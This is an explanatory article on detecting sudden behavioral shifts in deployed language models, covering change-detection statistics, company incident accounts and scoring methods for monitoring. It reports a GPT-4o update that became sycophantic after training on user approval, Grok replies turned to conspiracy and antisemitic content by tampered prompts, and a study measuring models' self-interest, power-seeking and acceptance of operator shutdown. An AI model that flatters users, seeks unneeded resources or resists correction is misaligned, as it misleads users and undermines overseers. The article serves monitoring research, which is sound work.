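# Detecting sudden shifts in the behavior of deployed AI models

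## What does it mean for a deployed model's behavior to shift suddenly?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run these models on servers, and people reach them through an app or an API, an interface that lets other software send a prompt and get a reply. The company can change what runs on the servers at any time. The model's replies may then become more flattering or less accurate, or it may refuse requests more readily, while its name stays the same. Detecting such a shift means working out from the replies, as early as possible, that something has changed. Statisticians call the general problem change detection, and manufacturers and network operators worked on it long before language models existed.

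### What can change behind one model name

The deployed system is everything that produces a reply to a user. It has four main parts, and a change to any of them can change the replies. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine the model's probabilities. The system prompt is the instructions that the company places before the user's first message. Settings control things like how long the model reasons before it answers. Serving software runs the computation on the company's chips.

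Companies often release new weights under an existing model name. OpenAI offers developers a model name, chat-latest, and its documentation page *Chat Latest* says the company will regularly update the version behind that name. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists such updates on June 24, August 6 and October 7, 2026. Developers who want stable behavior can usually choose a snapshot, a version that the company promises not to change, but users of the consumer app mostly can't. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the ChatGPT model GPT-4o in about a year. Each involved new post-training, the stage of training that shapes how a model answers, but users saw the name GPT-4o throughout.

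System prompts change with even less notice. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company periodically edits the prompt in its Claude apps, that these edits do not affect the API, and that some versions of the prompt are unpublished. Two people using the same Claude model on the same day may therefore be using different deployed systems. Changes to settings can also shift behavior. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes one wave of complaints in 2026 partly to a lower default for reasoning effort in its coding tool.

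Faults in serving software can do the same by accident. InfoQ (2025) reported on three overlapping infrastructure bugs at Anthropic, one of them in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. Repairs also count as changes. When OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug in two GPT-6 models on September 25, 2026, it advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. With open-weight models, which anyone may download and host, a model of the same name can run on many companies' infrastructure, and *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) treats each host's version as a separate service to measure.

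*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) adds some less innocent possible causes. A provider might store the weights at lower numerical precision to save money or switch to a smaller model at busy hours, or an attacker might plant a hidden behavior in the model. The paper notes that users have no practical way to verify that a provider keeps serving the same model.

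### Sudden shifts, slow drift and single bad replies

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, offer a formal definition of a behavioral shift. They choose a behavior, pick a metric $B$ that measures it, and line up successive versions of a model, $M_0, M_1, M_2$ and so on. A shift occurs at version $t$ when

$$|B(M_t) - B(M_{t-1})| > \varepsilon_B,$$

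where the threshold $\varepsilon_B$ depends on the metric and on what people use the model for. Their illustration is a medical assistant that ought to tell people with urgent symptoms to call for help at once. The original version does so on 85% of urgent prompts. A version with extra medical training does so on 90%, and a version with an added prompt for step-by-step reasoning on only 20%. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, the rise from 85% to 90% is too small to count and the fall to 20% is a shift.

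A threshold of this kind can miss slow drift. If the assistant's rate fell by one point a week, no week-to-week comparison would come near 10 points, yet within a year the rate would have dropped from 85% to 33%. Drift often originates outside the model, for example when a user population gradually brings different questions. A shift also has to persist, so a single bad reply does not count as one. If the assistant tells one person with chest pain to wait and see, the harm may be serious, but if later replies look like the earlier ones, the assistant was always liable to make that mistake at the same rate.

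The definition also assumes that someone knows when each version begins and can test the versions side by side. A person who sees only the replies has neither advantage, and their measurements vary even when the system hasn't changed.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

At each step a language model computes a score for every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. The software turns these scores into probabilities and then draws one token at random. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, then its probability is

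$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is a setting, the temperature, that controls how adventurous the draw is. With two candidate tokens scoring 2 and 1, the higher one has a 73% chance at temperature 1 and an 88% chance at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the software always takes the token with the highest score, which ought to make every repetition identical.

Even at temperature 0, a model can give different replies to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) reports sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 as New York City. The replies differed because the server's load varied. Servers process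 requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, which is enough to change the model's choice between two nearly tied tokens. With software that fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 replies were identical, but in a separate speed test such software took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26.

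This matters more for some models than others. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that repeating an identical prompt at temperature 0 gave a different output roughly a quarter of the time for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, and less than a tenth of the time for a small Llama model. Developers cannot always lower the temperature. OpenAI does not let them set it for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that the variation grows when a model acts as an agent, running searches or editing files, because one different token can lead to a different search and then to different results, which can change later steps. Live websites and databases also change between runs, regardless of what the model does.

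Even the measured rate of a behavior varies from one test to the next. Suppose someone tests the medical assistant on 20 urgent prompts, then does the same a week later. If each reply independently has an 85% chance of containing the right advice both times, the two measured rates will differ by more than 10 percentage points in about one comparison out of four. Under the threshold definition, that difference would count as a shift, even though the underlying rate hasn't changed.

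Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, draw the natural conclusion and treat each reply as one draw from a random variable. To describe a model's behavior on a task, they run the same prompt many times, each time with no memory of earlier runs, group replies that mean the same thing, and record how often each kind occurs. The behavior is the resulting distribution. To compare two distributions $p$ and $q$ they use, among other measures, the total variation distance,

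$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|,$$

which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Suppose the assistant used to send people for help 85% of the time, advise waiting 10% of the time and ask a question 5% of the time, and the new figures are 20%, 60% and 20%. The distance is half of 0.65 + 0.50 + 0.15, or 0.65. The number gives the size of the change; whether the change is for the worse is a separate judgment.

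The spread of a model's scores can shift as well as their average. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports scores for how strongly xAI's Grok 4 validated ethnonationalist pseudo-science. In October 2025, scores from the web version ranged from 10 to 92, with an average of 33. Two weeks later, with no documented change of version, they ranged from 70 to 75. A single score of 72 could have come from either period.

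### The problem in formal terms

Live traffic, the real conversations users have with a deployed system, seldom contains the same prompt twice in the same context. A monitor can instead track a score computed from each reply, such as 1 if the reply is flattering and 0 if it is not. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes treating these scores as a problem of statistical process control, the methods factories use to check whether a production line is still running as it should. The monitor's main task is then to detect whether the system's overall pattern of behavior has changed, rather than to judge whether a given answer is good.

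Write the scores in order of arrival as $Z_1, Z_2, Z_3$ and so on. In the simplest version of the problem, every score follows one distribution, the baseline $F_0$, until an unknown moment $\kappa$, the change point. From then on, the scores follow another distribution, $F_1$. A detector is a rule for when to stop and announce a change. In Xie's notation, it computes a running statistic $W_t$ from the scores so far and stops at

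$$\tau = \inf\{t \ge 1 : W_t(Z_1,\dots,Z_t) > b\},$$

that is, the first time the statistic exceeds a threshold $b$. The rule may use only scores that have already arrived. That restriction is obvious enough, but it is what separates monitoring from looking back over a finished record.

The announcement is called an alarm, or a false alarm if no change has occurred. The average run length (ARL) is the average number of observations until a false alarm when nothing changes, so a high ARL is good. The detection delay is the number of observations or the time from the change point to the alarm, and it should be short.

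A crude detector shows the trade-off between these quantities. Suppose that 10% of replies are flattering at baseline and that an update raises this to 50%. The statistic $W_t$ is the length of the current run of flattering replies, and the detector raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a chosen length. If successive replies are independent and no run is in progress when the change happens, the averages are as follows.

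| Alarm after | ARL (10% flattering) | Average detection delay (50% flattering) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 flattering replies in a row | 110 replies | 6 replies |
| 3 in a row | 1,110 replies | 14 replies |
| 4 in a row | 11,110 replies | 30 replies |

Each extra reply in the required run makes false alarms about ten times rarer and roughly doubles the delay. Whether an average of 1,110 replies between false alarms is acceptable depends on the volume. A service that scored a million replies a day under the three-in-a-row rule, restarting after each alarm, would get about 900 false alarms a day. About half of them would come within the first 770 replies after a restart.

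The rule also wastes information. Nine flattering replies out of twenty is very unusual at a baseline of 10%, but the rule raises no alarm if they are spread out. Better detectors, such as CUSUM, add up the evidence from every score. The trade-off still applies to every detector, though, and a change may go undetected if somebody reverses it before the alarm sounds.

### Watching as data arrive and looking back

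Researchers who have a complete record can look for a change offline. For each possible date, they compare all the data before it with all the data after it, then choose the date that best divides the record. This generally locates the change more accurately than live monitoring can, because it uses data from both sides of the change. Offline analysis is well suited to investigating what happened, but it comes too late to help users who encountered the changed system in the meantime.

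In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), researchers queried 53 model endpoints, the addresses at which an API serves a model, once a day for 23 days. They counted a change as persistent only if a measure of difference from the reference replies stayed below a threshold for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. Eight endpoints showed such a change. This rule screens out brief disturbances, but in live monitoring it would delay every alarm by at least four days.

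### When one interaction affects the next

The figures in the table depend on an assumption that does not hold for live traffic, because people react to what a model tells them and their next prompt includes the earlier exchange. Xie therefore records each interaction as a prompt, a reply and any feedback that follows from the user or a tool, and lets each depend on the whole history before it. Xie computes the score from this record.

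Dependence between replies can make false alarms much more frequent. Suppose that flattering replies still make up 10% of the total but come in clusters, so that half of them are followed by another flattering reply. The ARL of the three-in-a-row rule then falls from 1,110 replies to about 78, even though nothing about the system is changing. A company could weaken the dependence by scoring just one reply from each conversation, but it would then have fewer scores and would miss anything that shows up only late in long conversations.

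For such streams, Xie suggests redefining a change point as the moment when the distribution of the next score, given everything that came before, changes. Under this definition the clusters are part of the baseline, and an alarm should sound only if they become longer or more frequent than expected from the history. This makes modeling harder, because the monitor now needs a model of how scores normally follow one another as well as how high they normally are.

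Xie also includes changes outside the model. Work on machine learning has long dealt with concept drift, in which the data reaching a predictor change, or the relation between its inputs and the correct answers changes. In a deployed language model, the retrieval system, tools, user feedback and refusal policy can also change, and any of them may move the score. An alarm on live traffic is therefore a reason to investigate, and Xie lists audits, human review and suspending a feature among the possible responses. The article is a proposal and does not test any detector on real conversations. Xie also leaves open which score to watch, arguing that no single one suits every use.

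## How have sudden shifts been noticed so far, and how long did it take?

Between February 2025 and April 2026, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly explained ten changes in the behavior of their deployed models and how they responded. The first sign was usually complaints from users, which someone at the company still had to believe, trace to a cause and act on. None of the companies reports that an automated alarm came first, although OpenAI mentions unspecified "internal signals".

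The total delay has four parts: the time until the first sign, the time until the company accepts that the shift is real, the time to find the cause, and the time to undo the change. They don't always come in that order. OpenAI, for example, withdrew an update before it knew what was wrong with it. Some dates below are approximate because the companies gave only approximate ones.

| Change | Began | First sign | Accepted as real | Cause found | Undone |
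|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok prompt, first case | February 2025 | X users reading the prompt | by February 23 | visible in the prompt | by February 23 |
| GPT-4o update | April 24, 2025 | Testers before launch; users and internal signals after it | April 27 | early assessment on May 2 | April 27 to about April 29 |
| Grok prompt, second case | May 14, 2025 | X users and a reporter, May 14 | by May 15 | by May 15 | May 14, within hours |
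| Grok prompt, third case | July 7, 2025 | xAI, by its own account, on the morning of July 8 | July 8 | by July 11 | July 8, by switching replies off |
| Claude routing error | August 5, 2025 | Users, early August | late August | by September 4 | September 4 to 18 |
| Claude output corruption | August 25, 2025 | Users | about September 1 | by September 2 | September 2 |
| Claude compiler bug | about August 26, 2025 | Users | about September 1 | by September 12 | September 4 to 12 |
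| Claude Code reasoning effort | March 4, 2026 | Users, soon after | by April 7 | a deliberate change | April 7 |
| Claude Code memory bug | March 26, 2026 | Users | by about April 3 | by April 10 | April 10 |
| Claude Code length limit | April 16, 2026 | Anthropic's tests, during an investigation | by April 20 | by April 20 | April 20 |

### Grok: hours

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers posts on the social network X, where anyone can read its replies. xAI also left Grok's system prompt open to inspection, and the first sign of a shift appeared there in February 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that several X users had found a new instruction in the prompt to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed on February 23 that an employee had pushed the change and that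 xAI had reversed it after users reported it. eWeek adds that code reviewers had missed the new line. xAI did not have to search for the cause, because users had identified it in their reports.

The second change, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, was visible in Grok's replies. Someone had altered the prompt to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic, according to the company statement in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. People who asked about a baseball player's salary or the name of HBO's streaming service then got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) credits New York Times reporter Aric Toler with documenting the pattern first, on the same day. The replies stopped within a few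 hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. In its eventual statement, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI admitted that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes.

This shift was easy to notice because models almost never bring up South African politics when answering questions about baseball. A few screenshots were enough to rule out chance, and strangers could compare the replies because they were public. A few examples of flattery or sloppy code are weak evidence of a shift, because every model produces some of both.

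In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies, in some cases without being prompted to. According to xAI's explanation, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 brought back outdated instructions. The company says it noticed the bad replies the next morning. It switched the bot off 16 hours after the update, at about 3 p.m. To find the cause, engineers removed parts of the instructions and checked how the replies changed. They blamed several lines, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct."

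It is unclear when the shift began. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to a different change. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI edited Grok's public prompt to tell the bot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. If that edit caused much of the bad behavior, the shift began days earlier than xAI says, and the first sign took that much longer to appear. Both changes came before the worst replies, so the order of events can't show how much each contributed.

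It can also be hard to tell whether a company has fully undone a change. The Decoder reports that after the February reversal, Grok's answers to the same questions about Musk and Trump stayed softer than before. In April tests, it no longer named the two as major sources of disinformation, though xAI said the prompt had not changed. The outlet suspects that xAI used some other control, such as further training, but different search results could also explain the change. Users who can read the system prompt still see only one part of the deployed system.

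### GPT-4o: days

OpenAI began releasing its flattering GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. It did not announce the change in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. OpenAI says it monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, over the next two days, and that by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. The full reversal came about five days after the release began. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

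Diagnosis caused no delay, because the update was the obvious suspect and OpenAI still had the previous version. On May 2, OpenAI still called its explanation an "early assessment". It said that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to make the model more flattering. One of them rewarded the model for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

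Before launch, expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. The results of those tests generally looked good, and so did the results of the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared the results. OpenAI launched the update because of these results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

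The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI says the measures it uses in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, users' preferences between paired replies, and patterns of use. The update had been trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. If people tend to approve of replies that flatter them, training on approval produces flattery, and a test based on approval will rate the result as an improvement. A monitor that flagged sudden changes in approval in either direction might have prompted someone to read some of the replies. OpenAI doesn't say how much approval rose.

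### Three faults in serving Claude: weeks

Unlike the Grok and GPT-4o shifts, which reached many users at once, the faults that degraded Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025 spread unevenly. The first began on August 5, when a routing error started sending some short requests to servers configured for prompts of up to a million tokens. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of dated status notices, says the error affected only a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests until August 29. That day, a routine change in how Anthropic balanced load between servers made the error more common. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31.

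By then two more faults were active. On August 25 a misconfiguration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips, began corrupting the output of Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. At about the same time, a compiler bug began interfering with the step that selects the most likely next tokens, mainly in the smaller Haiku 3.5.

Users had been complaining since early August. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the early reports were hard to tell apart from normal variation in feedback, and the company started investigating only in late August, about three weeks later, when complaints became more frequent and persistent. The first fixes followed within days. The developer site FAUN.dev lists a rollback of the misconfiguration on September 2 and a routing fix on September 4. Repairs continued until September 18, when the routing fix was complete on Amazon's cloud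 platform, one day after Anthropic's status page had marked the incident resolved.

A fault that affects only some requests is hard to see in an overall average. Suppose that 10% of replies are normally poor and that a fault raises this to 50% for the requests it touches. If it touches 1% of requests, the overall rate rises to only 10.4%. If it touches 16%, the overall rate rises to 16.4%. Someone who examined the faulty servers separately would see the full jump to 50% in both cases. Some individual users may also see the fault's full effect. An unofficial summary, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), describes the routing as sticky, so a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Most other users were getting normal replies. On Google's cloud platform, the error affected fewer than four requests in a million, according to a passage quoted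 in a forum discussion of *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

Anthropic's evaluations didn't pick up the decline that users described, partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes," according to a company explanation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). A test that grades only the final answer will miss an error that the model makes and then repairs, although a person reading along may well notice it. According to the same passage, Anthropic's privacy rules restrict engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. These rules protect users, but they also kept engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs.

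The faults overlapped and each produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to one cause. InfoQ reports that Anthropic later promised more sensitive evaluations, quality checks in more places, and better tools for investigating user reports.

### Three changes to Claude Code: weeks again

Complaints about Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, began in March 2026 and again took weeks to resolve. This time the cause was three changes to the product built around the model, while the weights and the API were unaffected. Each change affected a different share of users on its own schedule, and Anthropic wrote that the combined effect "looked like broad, inconsistent degradation." The company began investigating reports in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its own staff's use of the tool reproduced the problems.

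The first change was deliberate. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, and it explained this in a message in the product. In internal tests, the change had slightly lowered intelligence and made waits much shorter. Users soon complained that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and it restored high effort on April 7, after 34 days. The cause was known from the start, but Anthropic took that long to decide that it had made the wrong tradeoff.

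With the second change, the main difficulty was finding the cause. Starting March 26, the software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour away, to save computation. A bug made it keep deleting reasoning at every later turn. Claude kept working but increasingly lacked any record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. Finding it took more than a week, because it appeared only in sessions that had sat idle and two unrelated experiments inside Anthropic hid it from the staff who tried to reproduce it. The bug also had effects beyond the text of the replies. It forced the servers to reprocess material they would normally have stored, and Anthropic thinks this explains separate complaints that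 usage limits were running out too fast.

The third change lasted four days. On April 16 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited most final replies to 100 words, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. As part of the investigation already under way, engineers then removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, and they withdrew the line in the April 20 release. A drop that small is easy to miss. If a model's success rate on coding tasks falls from 70% to 67%, and each version attempts a separate set of tasks, a single comparison needs nearly 3,800 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the conventional 5% significance level.

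Outside Anthropic, Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the model had become more likely to edit before researching. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the symptoms closely match the three causes Anthropic identified, though the company's account does not confirm every claim in Laurenzo's analysis.

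People outside the company find it harder to identify the cause of a shift than to notice it. In early April, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team responded on a forum to a detailed user analysis that attributed the drop in quality to updates made in February. He said one of the suspected changes hid the model's reasoning from the screen without affecting the reasoning itself. Such a change could mislead anyone who measures reasoning by how much of it is visible. The earliest of the three changes that Anthropic later acknowledged dates from March 4. The users were right that quality had fallen, but at least part of their explanation was wrong.

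Anthropic was slow to acknowledge the problems publicly. Fortune (2026) reports that it at first pointed to changes already listed in its changelog. It published its full explanation only on April 23, after all three problems had been fixed. There it said that users had allowed it to find the faults by sending feedback through the tool or posting specific, reproducible examples online, and it promised broader tests for every prompt change and more gradual rollouts. InfoQ mentions one user who still found the length instructions in the prompt after the announced reversal. This is weak evidence, but it is a good reason to check that a fix has reached everyone.

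### What these cases leave out

Every case here involves a shift that somebody noticed and a company chose to explain. A shift that made answers slightly worse on an uncommon subject, or one that users enjoyed, could have passed without comment. Shifts can also go unnoticed in automated use. A person working with a coding tool can see when quality drops, as one user quoted in InfoQ points out, but an unattended pipeline may pass bad output through several more tasks before anyone checks. The delays in the table are therefore probably shorter than is typical, since shifts that are obvious and quickly noticed are the most likely to be reported publicly.

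Companies also make changes without reporting any effect on behavior. On July 12, 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux announced changes to make GPT-5.6 Sol more efficient, with the exact impact "to be quantified and shared" (Willison, 2026). That referred to how quickly customers would use up their allowance, not to any change in the model's replies.

The number of false alarms is unknown as well. In both of its accounts, Anthropic mentions a normal level of variation in complaints, which suggests that some users report a decline even when nothing has changed. Companies have little reason to publish investigations of such complaints that found nothing. Status notices don't provide the number either. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), posted on October 27, opened as an investigation of a "potential issue" affecting three API services. It gave no cause at that stage and did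 not distinguish worse answers from slower ones.

With hindsight, Anthropic's three weeks of hesitation in August 2025 look too long. But a company that treated every cluster of complaints as serious might have spent much of the year investigating complaints that reflected no real change. To judge whether a formal detector would have done better, we would need to run it on scores from before and after each change, and on scores from quiet months to count its false alarms. The companies' accounts don't include these scores. OpenAI's launch tests could not have provided them for GPT-4o's flattery, because none of the tests tracked it.

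## How can values and tone be turned into numbers worth watching?

A detector works on numbers, so someone first has to decide how to score each reply. A useful score changes when the behavior in question changes, stays fairly still otherwise, and takes little enough computation to run on thousands of replies. Most scores require only the text of the replies. For live traffic, only the company and business customers can do the scoring, and the customers can score only their own users' conversations. Everyone else can score only the replies to prompts they send themselves. Scores that use a model's internal computations also require access to the machine that runs the model.

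### Words, style and meaning

The cheapest scores come from counting words. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, had five OpenAI models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. For each text they computed features such as the number of words, the variety of the vocabulary, and a sentiment score based on a dictionary of positive and negative words. To decide whether two samples came from the same model, they applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each feature. The test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions,

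$$D = \sup_x |F_1(x) - F_2(x)|,$$

where $F_1(x)$ is the share of texts in the first sample whose value is at most $x$, and $F_2(x)$ is the same share in the second. Because the test compares whole distributions, it can pick up a change in the spread of a feature even if the average stays put.

A serving fault may affect only some requests, so the researchers also mixed the output of two models. With 22,000 texts per sample, word count revealed a 3% difference in the mixture in every comparison and a 2% difference in 84% of them. No feature revealed a 1% difference, because replacing 1% of the texts can shift the cumulative distribution by at most 0.01, and with samples of this size a gap must be at least about 0.013 to be significant at the 5% level. The differences were easy to detect by word count because one model's texts were, on average, more than twice as long as the other's. Word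 count would probably also have revealed the 100-word limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code in April 2026, but it could miss a model becoming more flattering, since flattery doesn't have to make responses longer.

Average sentiment scores can reveal a change of tone that isn't obvious in individual replies. In another experiment, Dima and colleagues added a line to Llama 3's system prompt that called the model "the darkest and saddest LLM ever" and also told it to ignore this. Individual book reviews showed no obvious effect, but across 3,000 of them the average sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1, far more than chance would explain. The opposite line, about "the brightest and happiest LLM ever", also lowered the average, to 0.48, so the score helped detect a change but was a poor guide to what had changed.

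Watching many features at once means more false alarms. If eleven independent features each have a 5% chance of a false positive, at least one false positive will occur in 43% of comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of features, so each must pass a stricter test. With this correction, testing all the features together still detected a 3% difference in every comparison of the larger samples, nearly as good as the best single feature.

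A text embedding represents a text's meaning as a list of hundreds of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Computing one takes a single pass through a small model, and nobody has to name a behavior in advance. When Dima and colleagues reduced each embedding to a single number, they could reliably detect a 10% difference in the larger samples but never a 5% one. This is a weak test of embeddings in general, because the reduction discards most of the information, and some detectors instead learn from the data what to score. A shift in embeddings is also hard to interpret, because a change of topic can move them as easily as a change of tone.

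### Classifiers and judge models

A trained classifier learns from labeled examples, such as replies that people have marked as flattering or not, and estimates the probability that a new reply is flattering. It takes little compute to run, but each new behavior requires new labels. A judge model is a general-purpose language model given a rubric, which is a written description of what to look for and how to grade it. It can cover a new behavior with only a new rubric, but running a large model on every reply takes more compute.

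Companies can cut this cost by using a cheap classifier first. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes classifiers from Google DeepMind that use a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They performed at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash did as a judge, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using the classifiers first and passing only 8% of the traffic to Gemini gave fewer errors than using Gemini for everything. However, these classifiers process only what the user wrote. They are useful for finding dangerous requests, but a count of flagged inputs would mostly track what people ask rather than how the model answers.

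*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic software that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, prompting it to assess the conversation. Claude labels whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. The server still has the processed conversation in memory, so the assessment requires processing only the short instruction and generating a few tokens. On Claude Fable 5, the self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger judge labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Anthropic built the method to find misuse, but a monitor could also use the refusal labels to calculate a refusal rate for live traffic.

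### How small a shift can a judge resolve?

A rate from a judge means little without knowing how much it varies when nothing has changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, checks its instrument as a laboratory would check a new scale. The instrument is a fixed set of questions and a judge, Llama 3.3 70B. Thirty questions test self-interest, meaning whether a model turns down resources or influence that its task doesn't require. Another thirty test whether it lets its operator stop or modify it, and 35 are harmful requests it should refuse. The questions on self-interest and oversight each come in six paraphrases, making 180 probes per topic.

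The judge sorts each reply into a category. For self-interest, a reply can seek the extra resource, decline it or hedge, and only declining counts as aligned. A model version's score is its percentage of aligned replies. In a sample of 60 replies, the judge agreed with reviewers on 96% of those that took a clear position.

Kaplan uses a paired design, comparing two versions on the same questions. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the old and new versions' scores on question $i$, averaged over its paraphrases, the estimated shift over $n$ questions is

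$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(b_i - a_i).$$

A question that both versions answer poorly lowers both scores, so it has little effect on the difference between them. Because paraphrases of a question tend to get similar answers, the uncertainty calculation counts them together as one independent piece of evidence.

The null test ran every probe twice on each of 40 combinations of model version and settings, so the true difference between the two rounds was zero. The measured differences in self-interest averaged 0.6 percentage points, but individual differences were typically about 3 points in either direction. The 95% confidence intervals excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

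The smallest shift that the instrument would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. Its size in percentage points depends on the model's initial rate of aligned answers. Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on gives the aligned answer to about 95% of the self-interest probes, and the smallest detectable shift with the thirty questions is about 3 points. The rate is about 85% for the same model with reasoning off and about 63% for Llama 3.1 8B, and their smallest detectable shifts are between 6.5 and 11 points. Replies vary less when the rate is near the top of the scale, because a yes-or-no score with rate $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.05 at 95% and 0.23 at 63%. For the 35 harmful requests, which have no paraphrases, the smallest detectable shift is 11 to 23 points. Halving the detectable shift takes four times as many questions.

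Detecting changes in rare behaviors takes far more data. Kaplan calculates that a study needs about 4,000 independent replies from each version to distinguish a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% with the same 80% power.

The judge accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability in Kaplan's comparisons, and the models' own randomness accounted for most of the rest. When the judge scored the same 600 replies again, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Asking more questions would therefore improve precision more than using a better judge. However, this calculation covers only the judge's inconsistency, and leaves out any errors it makes the same way every time.

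### Shifts that averages and reasoning hide

To create shifts of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned (further trained) the models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. The comparison version received the same training with only correct answers. This control, which Ciaperoni and colleagues also call for, works like a placebo. It mattered here because even training on correct answers lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 points.

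The table shows how much Qwen's rate of aligned answers on self-interest differed from the comparison version's. The last column gives an internal reading of power-seeking, as a percentage of the shift caused by fully harmful training.

| Harmful share of training answers | Shift with reasoning on | Shift with reasoning off | Internal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 20% |
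| 50% | −0.9 points | −15.0 points | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 points | −36.1 points | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points | 100% |

The version trained on data in which three-quarters of the answers were harmful looked the same as the comparison version with reasoning on, but gave far fewer aligned answers with reasoning off. On medical questions that were not in its training data, it gave harmful advice 2% of the time with reasoning and 42% without.

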